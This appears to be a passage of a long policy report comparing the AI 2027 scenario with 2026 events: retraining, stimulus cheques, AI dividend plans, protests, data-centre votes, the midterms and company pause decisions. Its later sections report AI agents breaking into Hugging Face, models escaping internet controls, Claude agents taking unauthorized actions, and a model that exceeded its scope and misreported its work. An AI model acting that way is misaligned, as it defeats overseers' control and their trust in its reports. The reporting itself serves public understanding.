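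For workers who did get help, the measured effects depend on how long researchers followed them. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, compared participants with similar unemployed people who were not eligible. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned either about the same as the others or $3,300 less, depending on the comparison group. Their total income over the four years was lower even with the extra payments, since many were studying while the others worked. D'Amico and Schochet warn that four years may be too short to judge the program, and that many participants finished their courses during a severe recession.

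*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained? (2022)*, a Census Bureau working paper, reaches a better result with a stronger method. The officials who decided applications varied in leniency, and workers were assigned to them more or less by chance, so the paper could compare people who differed mainly in their luck. Among 300,000 workers, those whose applications succeeded earned $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain faded over time. The $50,000 is real help, but it is less than a quarter of what a long-serving worker typically loses.

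In *AI 2027*, the White House does not have ten years to respond. A worker who started a retraining course in August 2027 would still be taking it when the Oversight Committee voted in October, and might finish after AI had learned the new job too.

The White House in *AI 2027* mainly wants calm, however, and aid to displaced workers has a better record of producing that. Margalit found that between 2000 and 2004, job losses from trade reduced the president's vote less in areas where the government had certified more of the affected workers for training and income support. The scenario's offer of training is therefore a reasonable bet, but it could backfire. Balcazar and Lee (2025) found that when officials were slow to process applications, the waiting communities turned against open trade. An offer of training that reaches people a year late may be worse for the government than the scenario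 assumes.

### How fast Congress can send money

Cheques are much quicker. *AI 2027* models its payments on the pandemic's economic impact payments, which Congress approved three times in twelve months.

| Law | Payment | House vote | Senate vote | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act, March 2020 | $1,200 per adult, $500 per child | Voice vote | 96–0 | President signed on 27 March; first transfers on 11 April |
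| December 2020 relief act | $600 per adult and per child | 359–53 | 92–6 | Both houses voted on 21 December; President signed on 27 December |
| American Rescue Plan, March 2021 | $1,400 per adult and per child | 220–211 | 50–49 | Sponsors introduced it on 24 February; President signed on 11 March |

Full pandemic stimulus payments went to single people earning up to $75,000 and couples earning up to $150,000, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Breaking Down $800 Billion in Economic Impact Payments*. The government made more than 476 million payments totaling $814 billion, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Three rounds of stimulus checks* (2022). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counts about 165 million recipients and reports that the money reduced financial hardship.

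The nine decisive months of *AI 2027* leave plenty of time to send people money. Divided government wouldn't necessarily prevent it either. In 2020, a Democratic House and a Republican Senate and President agreed on the first two rounds of pandemic payments because the emergency was undeniable. More than three million Americans applied for unemployment insurance in a single week of March 2020, and nobody could blame them for losing their jobs. By the third round, the parties disagreed about whether the emergency still justified the cost, and the bill passed without a Republican vote, as the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *H.R.1319* (2021) notes. A one-point rise in unemployment over a year, during a stock market boom, would look much more like March 2021 than March 2020. Congress might still pay in those conditions, but probably only if one party controlled both chambers or feared the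 next election.

### Do voters reward the payments?

Hale (2022), in *A "Terrific Symbol"*, tested whether the first round won support for Donald Trump. Most people received the money by bank transfer, but others got a paper cheque with Trump's name on it. In early May 2020 some of those cheques had arrived and others were still in the post, for reasons that had little to do with politics. In a survey of 2,000 people, those who had received a cheque rated their likelihood of voting for Trump 0.44 points higher on a six-point scale. Most of the gain came from non-Republicans. The bank transfers had no clear effect.

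Only 9% of those surveyed had received a cheque by then, and Hale can't say whether the effect lasted until November, when Trump lost the election. People who did not see where the money came from apparently gave him little credit for it.

The evidence from Italy is better because it comes from actual votes. In 2014 the governing Democratic Party began paying about ten million employees an extra €80 a month, with the first payments arriving in the week of the European elections. The economist Silvia Vannutelli, summarising her research for the Cato Institute, estimates that the bonus raised the party's share of the vote by about four points. Part of the gain remained in 2019, after the party had lost power. When the government told 1.5 million people to repay a bonus they had received by mistake, their support for the party fell sharply. The gain was larger where recipients had middle incomes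 than where they were poor. If AI displaces office workers first, politicians would have a strong electoral reason to pay them.

American evidence suggests a shorter effect. *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders' Electoral Fortunes?* examined states that added their own tax credit for low-paid workers. Governors who introduced the credits gained votes and approval in the first years, but the effect then wore off.

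These studies support the scenarios' assumption that payments create goodwill for a while. They don't measure whether recipients stopped objecting to whatever eliminated their jobs, and a voter who is grateful to the President for a cheque may still want AI stopped.

### What it would cost to replace wages

The pandemic payments were large in total but small for anyone who had lost a job. A single adult who qualified for all three received $3,200, which is less than three weeks' pay for somebody earning $60,000 a year, the round figure used in the table.

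| Displaced workers | Cost per year | Compared with all three rounds of COVID payments ($814 billion) | Cost if the state replaces half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $60 billion | 7% | $30 billion |
| 5 million | $300 billion | 37% | $150 billion |
| 20 million | $1.2 trillion | 147% | $600 billion |

For one million workers, this would cost about as much as an ordinary government programme. At about 13.6 million workers, the yearly cost would pass the $814 billion that the pandemic payments cost in total. At 20 million, about one worker in eight, it would equal about a sixth of current federal spending. The true cost would be higher, because people who lose their wages also stop paying tax on them.

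The cost would be lower if most of the displaced workers found other work. Someone who had earned $60,000 and took a 15 to 25% pay cut would lose $9,000 to $15,000 a year, so covering that loss for five million people would cost $45 to $75 billion a year. Trade Adjustment Assistance did this on a small scale for workers over 50, paying up to half the difference in wages for two years. The affordable remedies therefore suit a future in which AI pushes people into worse jobs. If it leaves them with no job to move to, as in the later years of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, the government has to pay the larger sums every year.

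### AI and jobs so far

The evidence that AI has reduced employment is strongest for young workers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to study the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, after accounting for changes at each firm. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. A Danish study that year by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. It ruled out average effects on either of more than a few per cent, even among heavy chatbot users.

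The Danish and American findings can both be true, because the Danish study mostly measured people who already had jobs, whereas the American decline may come from employers hiring fewer beginners. In March 2026 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth still called research on the extent of job loss inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. That summer Noema reported that graduates had booed speakers who praised AI, and cited analysts at the Bank of America Institute who found that recent productivity gains were going to profits while labour's share of national income fell. Neither the booing nor the analysts' finding establishes that AI caused the graduates' trouble finding work, since employers also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or after they have hired too many people.

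If young people are the first to lose out, the scenarios' remedies miss them. Unemployment insurance and Trade Adjustment Assistance are for people who have lost a job, so a graduate who never got one usually can't claim either. The harm is also harder to see, as in *Europe 2031*, because layoff notices don't record jobs that employers decide not to fill. Cheques to everyone would reach these graduates, which is one reason AI dividend proposals appeal to politicians who talk to them.

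### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, several politicians and companies proposed ways to share AI's profits. Alex Bores gave Axios the details of his AI dividend in April, and Noema described most of the other proposals that summer.

| Proposer | What the public would get | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Direct payments once AI "meaningfully displaces" workers; also training and AI oversight | A tax on AI use, public shares in AI companies, fewer tax breaks for replacing workers |
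| OpenAI | A "public wealth fund" in which every citizen has a stake | Sam Altman suggests a 2.5% levy on large companies, paid in shares |
| Anthropic | A national fund with stakes in AI | Not specified by Noema |
| Bernie Sanders | A fund that makes direct payments and pays for services, with votes on company boards | A one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in shares |
| Elizabeth Warren | Health care, education, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance | Higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a tax on large data centres |

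President Trump called the idea of public shares "very interesting". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, likes a public fund but wants people to hold ordinary index funds, so that the government doesn't own AI companies. All of these were still proposals in the summer of 2026, and none appears to have become law since. The closest existing policy, a $1,000 government deposit into investment accounts for young children under a law Trump signed in 2025, is unrelated to job loss.

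A wealth fund also takes a long time to pay people substantial amounts. If it spent 4% of its value each year, it would need $1.5 trillion to replace $60,000 a year in lost pay for one million workers, and $30 trillion for 20 million. A single 2.5% levy would raise $1.5 trillion only if the companies paying it were worth $60 trillion, roughly as much as the American stock market in 2025. Sanders's proposed 50% would fill a fund much faster. Altman met him and agreed with the aim but thought 50% was too extreme. A fund could also grow quickly if AI companies became as valuable as they do in the scenarios, but displaced workers would already need the money by then.

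Bores wants his version in place before AI displaces workers. He compares it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire, and argues that it will be too late to legislate once jobs have gone and wealth has concentrated. The trigger would be hard to apply because somebody has to decide when AI has "meaningfully" displaced workers, and employers give many reasons for cutting staff. The commission that once decided whether imports had caused a layoff rejected every applicant for more than six years. A trigger tied to a published statistic, such as the employment rate, would be harder to obstruct, but it would also start payments in an ordinary recession.

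Unlike the other proposals, Sanders's would give the public a say in the companies' decisions as well as money. The government would hold voting shares and as many board seats as the companies' own directors, and could block decisions it thought harmful. In *AI 2027* an angry public gets cheques while ten people keep control of the AI, and the companies' 2026 proposals similarly offer a share of the profits but no vote on what they build. Under Sanders's proposal, citizens' influence would still be indirect, because the President would presumably choose the government's board members.

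## 2026: protests, data-centre disputes and the midterm elections

In *AI 2027*, Americans take direct action on AI once in 2026, when 10,000 people march in Washington because they fear for their jobs. The real marches against AI companies that year were far smaller. Opposition to data centres, which the scenario hardly mentions, involved many more people and changed more decisions than the marches did, and voters took that opposition to the ballot on 3 November.

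### Marches and walkouts

The largest American march on the AI companies took place in San Francisco on 11 July. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) puts the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* uses a lower count from the San Francisco Chronicle. RF-News' *San Francisco*, from the news site of a small German Marxist party, gives about 350 and calls the march the largest demonstration against AI development in American history. The highest count is 4% of the crowd in the scenario.

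Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, led the march. His group, Stop the AI Race, wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Some marchers also complained about job cuts and rising rents. The group's website cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked him in January about a collective pause. Trazzi's marches can't have prompted that answer, because they took place in March and July.

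Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people marched past the AI companies' offices in London at the end of February. An earlier protest, in the summer of 2025, had drawn a few dozen. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group that a founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion helped start. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would be legally binding, which is more than Landemore asks of the AI companies.

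The crowds did not grow much after the summer's alarming news. In November, Pause AI UK again brought out hundreds in London, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. On 14 November, only about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco, the Greek site Enikos reported in *«Stop The AI Race»*. They wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet the following week, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities that weekend, which may have spread their supporters thinly. Still, the crowds stayed small even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face since the July march. In *AI 2027*, a fictional leak with a similar message causes a national uproar.

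A wider group of organisations joined the National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the trade union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement among the partners. Organisers expected walkouts in more than 50 places, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. They wanted a halt to new AI development until the public had more say, a share of the profits and better protection.

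Each crowd added its own concerns. The students in Florida worried about surveillance. The head of the Massachusetts teachers' union called for "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). In Denver, people rallied outside the state's utility regulator to demand a moratorium, Denver7 reported in *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. None of the three stations estimated the crowds. The groups involved matter more than the turnout, because *AI 2027* includes no unions or standing campaign groups, whereas several had joined forces in these protests a year before the scenario's leak.

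The biggest protests of the year were probably the data-centre protests on 18 July. Dawn's *Data centre protests held across US as backlash grows* reports at least 125 locations. The organisers counted 142 in 42 states, though most of the gatherings drew a few dozen people, according to TVN24's *Amerykanie w ponad 140 miejscach protestowali przeciwko centrom danych*. If an average of 40 people attended each one, about 5,700 took part. That is more than half the size of the scenario's march, but they were mostly in smaller towns and not outside the White House.

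HumansFirst, the group behind these protests, comes from Trump's movement. Its co-founder Amy Kremer once led part of the Tea Party and later Women for Trump. The organisers want open decisions, protection for water and other resources, well-paid union jobs, and penalties for developers who break promises. In some towns, officials had signed non-disclosure agreements with developers, so residents learned of projects late. A developer could meet all of these demands and still build a data centre, and Kremer and some of the other organisers oppose moratoriums like New York State's.

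### Refusing data centres

More than 500 local jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans on data centres before the November elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how many projects were cancelled, because some of these places may never have interested a developer and a temporary moratorium may only delay a project. A company turned away by one jurisdiction can also try others among the nearly 39,000 US counties, cities and towns with their own governments, although far fewer have enough land and electricity.

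People's reasons for opposing data centres suggest that many would accept them elsewhere. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Like the neighbours of the Sentinel missile bases, most objectors were worried about their own area.

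Texas went furthest in changing its policy. Governor Greg Abbott had called the state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. In 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, Nazzaro and Frazin reported in The Hill (*Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials shut down the system that had approved them automatically.

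Public opposition may well have caused Abbott's reversal. He had strong reasons to keep welcoming the industry, but he changed course during an election campaign, as opposition grew. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser who worked on campaigns in Texas, also attributes the change to public resistance, though he hadn't seen Abbott's private polling. The effect on construction is less clear. A halt to new permits doesn't affect projects that already have them, and the gaps in the system suggest that the announcement came before anybody had worked out how to enforce it.

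It is also unclear whether local refusals reduce total construction or only change where it happens. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, and Elon Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Both men seem to think construction could move, though their remarks are not evidence that it has. In *Europe 2031*, Atlas takes its robot factories abroad partly for this reason.

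Denying permits also takes time to have an effect, because a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build. A permit denied in late 2026 affects the computing power available in 2028. That is too late on *AI 2027*'s timetable, in which OpenBrain develops superintelligence on machines that are already running. If AI research takes several more years, as in *Europe 2031* or *AI 2040: Plan A*, counties that deny permits in 2026 could have a real effect on its pace.

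### AI companies' money in the campaign

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules.

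The $125 million that news reports often give for Leading the Future was the network's own total for the second half of 2025, and its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First's committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' review of federal records in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

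The campaign for regulation was at least as well funded as its opponents. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Musk spent far more than either group. NDTV Profit puts his spending at more than $445 million, and Nazzaro and Frazin put it at a reported $474 million or more.

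The best-known contest was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against one candidate, Alex Bores, because he had written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost despite the $15 million Public First spent to help him. He blamed AI "oligarchs", but his supporters had nearly twice as much to spend as his opponents, so the industry's money can't be the whole explanation.

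Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* dates his withdrawal to September. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, also distanced himself from it in October. Like Google's engineers in 2018, OpenAI's staff had influence from inside the company, in this case over how its president spent his own money.

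Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can introduce an unknown candidate. By late October they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by The Intercept. The Intercept's reporter thinks the networks pulled back once they saw how unpopular data centres and AI were.

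Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. Some later disappointed it. For example, it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported the state AI rules that its donors oppose.

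The money may still influence legislation after the election. A federal AI law needs the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the President's signature, so an industry that wants no law has to win over only a minority of senators. A spokesman for Leading the Future made the same point about the 60 votes when commenting on the results.

### 3 November

Democrats won the House and defeated Republicans in states that had seemed safe. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), a Politico report on the results, describes the role of AI in several of the main races. The table combines this account with those of NDTV Profit and The Hill.

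| Race | How AI came into it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa (Democrat) promised a moratorium on data centres and called Abbott's pause "in name only" | Hinojosa beat Abbott |
| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown (Democrat) attacked Jon Husted for supporting tax breaks for data centres | Brown beat Husted |
| South Carolina Senate | Two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews, in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024 |
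| Colorado, 8th House district | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) campaigned on the state AI law he had helped to write | Rutinel won |
| California House seat | Public First supported Scott Wiener (Democrat), who wrote that state's AI law | Wiener won |

Opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on the issue. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to get them built. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review such projects. Ohio held 21 of the contests, and 11 of its municipalities passed outright bans. In Alhambra, California, 82% voted for a ban.

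These votes are the clearest recorded public decisions on AI so far, and no scenario forecast includes anything like them. Many are binding, and nobody has to infer what the voters meant. But places probably held them because residents were already angry, so a 40–1 result does not show how the average American town would vote.

### Did AI decide any races?

Exit polls and later polling seem to contradict each other. In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI ranked last in his survey, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote.

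The difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. A voter who rates issues separately can call five of them major, whereas someone who has to pick one may choose the cost of living. Buchanan's 1% also matches Gallup's October result. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one, which supports both results. Buchanan's respondents also wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, and ranked them alongside health insurers and drug companies as targets.

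The survey researchers in TPM make the best statistical case that opposition to data centres helped Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposition and support for Democrats remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But their data can't show whether the opposition or the support for Democrats came first. Trump had praised data centres and mocked people who refused them, so some voters may have turned against data centres because they already disliked him. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

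Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called the election a referendum on Trump and the economy, and dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting". Public First and its allies, who disagree, also have an interest in how the election is interpreted, because they want politicians to fear AI as an issue. The national result supports Kovacevich. Democrats would very likely have won the House even without the data-centre disputes, because the governing party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters' main complaint was the cost of living.

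Individual races are harder to judge. In Texas, Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs a group campaigning for AI safeguards, thinks Abbott would have done better with a firmer and earlier moratorium, but he hesitates to say that Abbott would have won. In Ohio, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee said that data centres, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee wrote this before the result, when it was trying to save the seat, so it is better evidence than anything the winners said afterwards. If AI decided any important race on 3 November, it was probably this one.

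There was a smaller sign of the same thing in 2025, when voters were again more concerned about electricity bills than about AI. Voters in Georgia removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates electricity prices after the main utility had raised household bills six times in two years, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025).

### How the parties divide

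Ordinary Democrats and Republicans disagree less about data centres than their leaders do. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, sees little difference between the parties' voters in the areas that passed restrictions.

Among Republicans, the main dispute is between Trump and candidates who have to face these voters. Abbott and Ken Paxton, who lost the Texas Senate race, both changed their positions as the backlash grew. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist on technology, said the party's "beat China" message had failed where it was most needed. If Joynes is right, one part of *AI 2027* is less plausible, in which the Vice President wins in 2028 on a promise to beat China and stay safe.

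Democrats disagree about how far to restrict data centres. Hinojosa wants to stop construction in Texas, and Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium until strong regulations are in place. Mamo thinks a national ban would be a mistake because some places want the investment. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 of help from Leading the Future, stresses "American innovation and competitiveness". On 29 October progressives in the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the AI boom collapses. In *Imagine*, the heroine begins to fight such a bailout only after the banks have failed.

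*AI 2027* may be right that candidates' positions on AI converge when voters are angry, since Abbott's position ended up close to that of his opponent, Hinojosa. But AI remained an issue in the Texas campaign. Hinojosa questioned whether Abbott meant what he said, and voters either believed her or preferred her for other reasons. Nobody makes that argument against the Vice President in the scenario's 2028 race.

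The election also gave Democrats control of the House, a result that *AI 2027* leaves open. They will chair its committees from January 2027, and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue. The committees could therefore question the companies nine months before the leak in the scenario, but they would have to know what to ask about.

### Toward 2028

Chris McGuire's forecast that AI policy will be the top issue of 2028 rests mainly on the speed of the technology. In his essay for CFR, he assumes that AI capability doubles every four months and calculates that the best models will be 250 times more capable by election day than when he was writing. For that growth to influence voters, people would have to lose work and blame AI for it. McGuire considers a "draconian pause" as unsustainable as the present lack of federal rules. He also warns that the longer Congress waits,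 the more likely it is to legislate badly in a crisis.

Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, wrote in the summer that Democrats might well take Congress, which they did, and that 2028 would be the first "AI election". He expects the main issues to be regulation and who shares the profits. He says many people see Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, as the early favourite for the Democratic nomination. Newsom signed the first state law on the most advanced models, opposes a one-time tax on billionaires, and wants families to own shares in the AI economy. He sees a "new coalition" of manual workers and young graduates who can't get a job interview.

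Jon Ossoff, a Georgia senator whom some Democrats see as a presidential candidate, used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their AI could cause human extinction. In *AI 2027*, that danger becomes a political issue only after the leak of October 2027. But Ossoff's remark did not commit him to any policy, and Newsom's plan would share the profits of the AI race without slowing it. The scenario's 2028 candidates don't offer to stop AI either.

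The boldest promises of 2026 were about data centres. Hinojosa's moratorium is as dramatic as the ideas that *AI 2040: Plan A* expects from candidates in 2028, but it restricts where companies may build, not what they may develop. A presidential candidate could campaign on it more easily than on a treaty with China, because people can see data centres and already know whether they want them.

The industry's money had its clearest success in a primary, the stage at which the populists lose in *Europe 2031*. Leading the Future helped to beat Bores and largely stayed out of the contested autumn races, and it intends to keep spending in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Guardrails Alliance, a labour-backed committee that favours regulation, has said it will oppose the industry's candidates. Hinojosa's victory suggests that a populist who gets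 through the primary can win, even in Texas. Angry voters in 2026, like those in 2008, turned to the other main party rather than to an independent like Kate Park.

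## Summer and autumn 2026: who decided on pauses, releases and agreements

On 3 November 2026 voters settled 41 local contests over data centres. They had no vote on whether companies should stop training their most capable models, which models went on sale, or what the United States agreed with China about AI. Company leaders and President Trump made those decisions, and the public often heard about them afterwards.

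### OpenAI's first pause

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the public hadn't heard of it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion and would presumably have kept looking for the attacker.

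A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI says the people who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know how serious the agents' behavior was. Eight weeks passed between the first signs and the public admission, and OpenAI attributes most of the delay to its failure to understand what it had seen.

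After the attack, OpenAI stopped its best models from doing research tasks that involved running code or using the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and it held back its largest planned run. The public learned of this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

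That statement attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI had disclosed its worry about Astra much faster, telling Axios within a day of reaching that conclusion, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August.

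The decision to resume training got less notice than the decision to stop. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced it four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), so nobody outside the company had a chance to object beforehand. In the same post, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

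The posts use "we" throughout and don't name the people who decided. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the usual procedure is for a group of senior staff to recommend safeguards, the company's leadership to accept or reject the advice, and a board committee to oversee the result. These groups total at most a few dozen people, none of whom is accountable to voters.

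### What Anthropic disclosed

On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it revealed that it had paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside tests of their hacking ability. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement.

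The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because one was about a general pause and the other about particular kinds of training. But those weeks probably included 14 August. If so, readers who learned that month that Anthropic saw no need to pause could not have known that part of its training had stopped.

Anthropic's reason was a series of incidents like OpenAI's, though smaller. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another on 4 August. In October the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. The first of these became public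 up to five months after it was sent. The applications did little harm, but this case and the one the Institute reported show that people outside a company can make such incidents public without a leak from an employee.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September and called for the whole industry to "pace the frontier". OpenAI agreed that pacing made sense. Neither company had promised to slow down alone for long, and Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause. In the autumn Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. If so, this was the year's only pause that safety incidents don't explain. Anthropic may have meant to show that pacing was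 practical, though it was also preparing to go public.

### A model withheld and another released

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got past controls meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. This time the company announced the pause while it was still in force.

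Late in September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

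OpenAI therefore gave up a product launch for safety, which OpenBrain never does in the months before the committee's vote. But business customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so commercial sense would have led to the same decision. The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

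The new model was rated Critical for cyberattacks too. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI sold the model to anyone with a ChatGPT Plus subscription and published the rating, whereas in *AI 2027* OpenBrain keeps a model with that ability to itself. The public in 2026 therefore knew more about the state of the technology than the public in the scenario, but it had no more say over whether the model should exist.

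### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. In the one-page accord, the companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, check that the monitoring works, accept outside audits and involve their boards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called this "self-policing" and the commitments "morally binding", but they have no legal force. The firm notes that concern about AI safety and calls for regulation had been growing, and that the White House "apparently went in the other direction".

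Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was at the meeting that produced the Accord, but Congress as a whole had no part in it. Similarly, only seven members of Congress knew the purpose of the money for the atomic bomb. But in 2026, any member could read the Accord the same day and propose something stronger.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would advise him on AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among its members. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a vice chair. The Force must report to Trump within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. That is three months after the midterms, so voters could judge his decision to create the Force but not its recommendations.

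The public has a formal route into this body, which will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But none of the reported members or outside participants represents consumers, public interest groups or religious organisations. The White House released little detail about the Force, so most of what is known about its charter comes from press reports. RedState, a site that supports Trump, reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the first meeting dealt partly with carrying out the Accord and keeping up a dialogue with the leading companies.

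Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public relations exercise. Under its charter, the Force is considering whether the law should require companies to tell the government about security breaches and about models that try to get round their safeguards, which could answer his doubt. Such a rule would shorten the delays of the summer, at least for officials. The public would hear sooner only if the government published the reports.

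### Washington and Beijing

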